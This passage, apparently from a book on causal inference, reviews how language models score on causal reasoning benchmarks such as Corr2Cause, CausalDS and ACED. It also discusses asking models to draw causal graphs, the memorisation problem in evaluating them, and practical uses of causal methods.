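The first tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, gave contradictory results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 chose the right direction for about 97% of the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, on which the additive noise method had scored 63%. But the additive noise method had only numbers to work with, while GPT-4 was given the names of the variables and could use facts from its training text, such as that altitude affects temperature.

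Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed that advantage the same year with a test called Corr2Cause. A language model is given the correlations and independences between variables with names like A and B, and must decide, much as the PC algorithm would, whether a causal claim follows. The 17 models they tried did little better than guessing. Also in 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text but cannot reason causally.

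Those results come from models that are now several generations old. Two benchmarks from 2026 test current models on newly generated problems, so the answers cannot have been in any model's training data.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests twelve language models on problems generated from hidden structural causal models. For each problem, the language model gets a story that describes the causal graph and a table of data, and it can write and run code. It must answer questions from all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, and decline when the graph does not identify the answer. All twelve recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly. On yes-or-no decisions, including whether to decline, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 96% of the time on a realistic exam and 90% on a harder one. The weakest, Gemma 4 26B, was right 59% and 47% of the time.

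The models' most common reasoning error was to call an unidentifiable effect identifiable, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable. Human analysts make this mistake too. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. As with the tutoring vouchers, the graph alone does not give the average effect, here of irrigation on erosion. The models' 95% intervals also missed the true effect too often, mostly because they were too narrow.

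Finding causes by experiment is harder than reading a graph from a story that states them, which tests comprehension. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other system whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls and allowed 15 experiments. Each control's causal role was random, so knowledge of real greenhouses helped little. To succeed, a model had to recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause correctly.

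| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and all models with downloadable weights | Under 4% |

The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. Nearly all of them failed on systems with two independent causes, and Astra repaired only 6% of these systems. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked specific questions, such as whether one variable affects another, Gemini got 96% right after requesting its own data. Astra got 62% right in the same set-up, so a model that is better at answering causal questions is not necessarily better at finding out what is wrong.

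These results are hard to reconcile with the parrot argument, at least for the best models. A program that could only repeat causal statements would not repair a system whose causes somebody had just assigned at random. "No intelligence" also seems an unfair description of a program that repairs such systems in 43% of cases within 15 experiments. But the same figures show that current models are unreliable at investigating causes.

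### Asking a language model for the graph

Drawing the graph is the hardest step for many analysts, so an obvious use of language models is to ask them to draw it. Researchers have also used them to supply background knowledge, to orient links that independence tests leave undirected, and to suggest experiments. In the earlier chain from rain to a slippery pavement, for instance, any language model could orient both links using common facts about weather.

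Language models can legitimately rely on memory, as human experts do, but this makes them hard to evaluate. The protein network of Sachs and colleagues was published in 2005, so a model that reproduces the accepted graph may have memorized it, including any mistakes biologists have made. In that case, a high score doesn't show how well the model would do with proteins nobody has studied.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by inventing new systems or shuffling the causal roles, as Chen and colleagues did. An analyst studying a real system can't do either, but can treat the proposed graph as a hypothesis, derive its independences by d-separation, and test them on the data. These tests will catch some errors, but not a wrong arrow within an equivalence class, where the model had to rely on its memory because the data could not determine the arrow's direction.

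### Where the methods are in use

People regularly use causal methods when they want to know the effect of a particular decision, such as prescribing a drug, and have records instead of an experiment. To adjust for forty control variables, an analyst needs good predictions of the outcome and of who receives the treatment, and a flexible machine learning program can supply both. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) found that a model trained in advance on many tables had practical advantages over the usual programs for this task. Pearl accepts such uses, because once an analyst has derived the formula for the effect, estimating it is an ordinary statistical problem. Free software can now derive the formula too, and Leban and colleagues used two such packages to mark their exams.

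Causal graphs and the do-calculus are still little used in training large neural networks. Developers of image classifiers and language models rely mainly on large and varied data, and the tests of invariant risk minimisation gave them little reason to change. The theory of transportability is complete, but using it requires a diagram of how two populations differ, and few people who train such networks could draw one. Causal representation learning has so far produced more theorems than applications.
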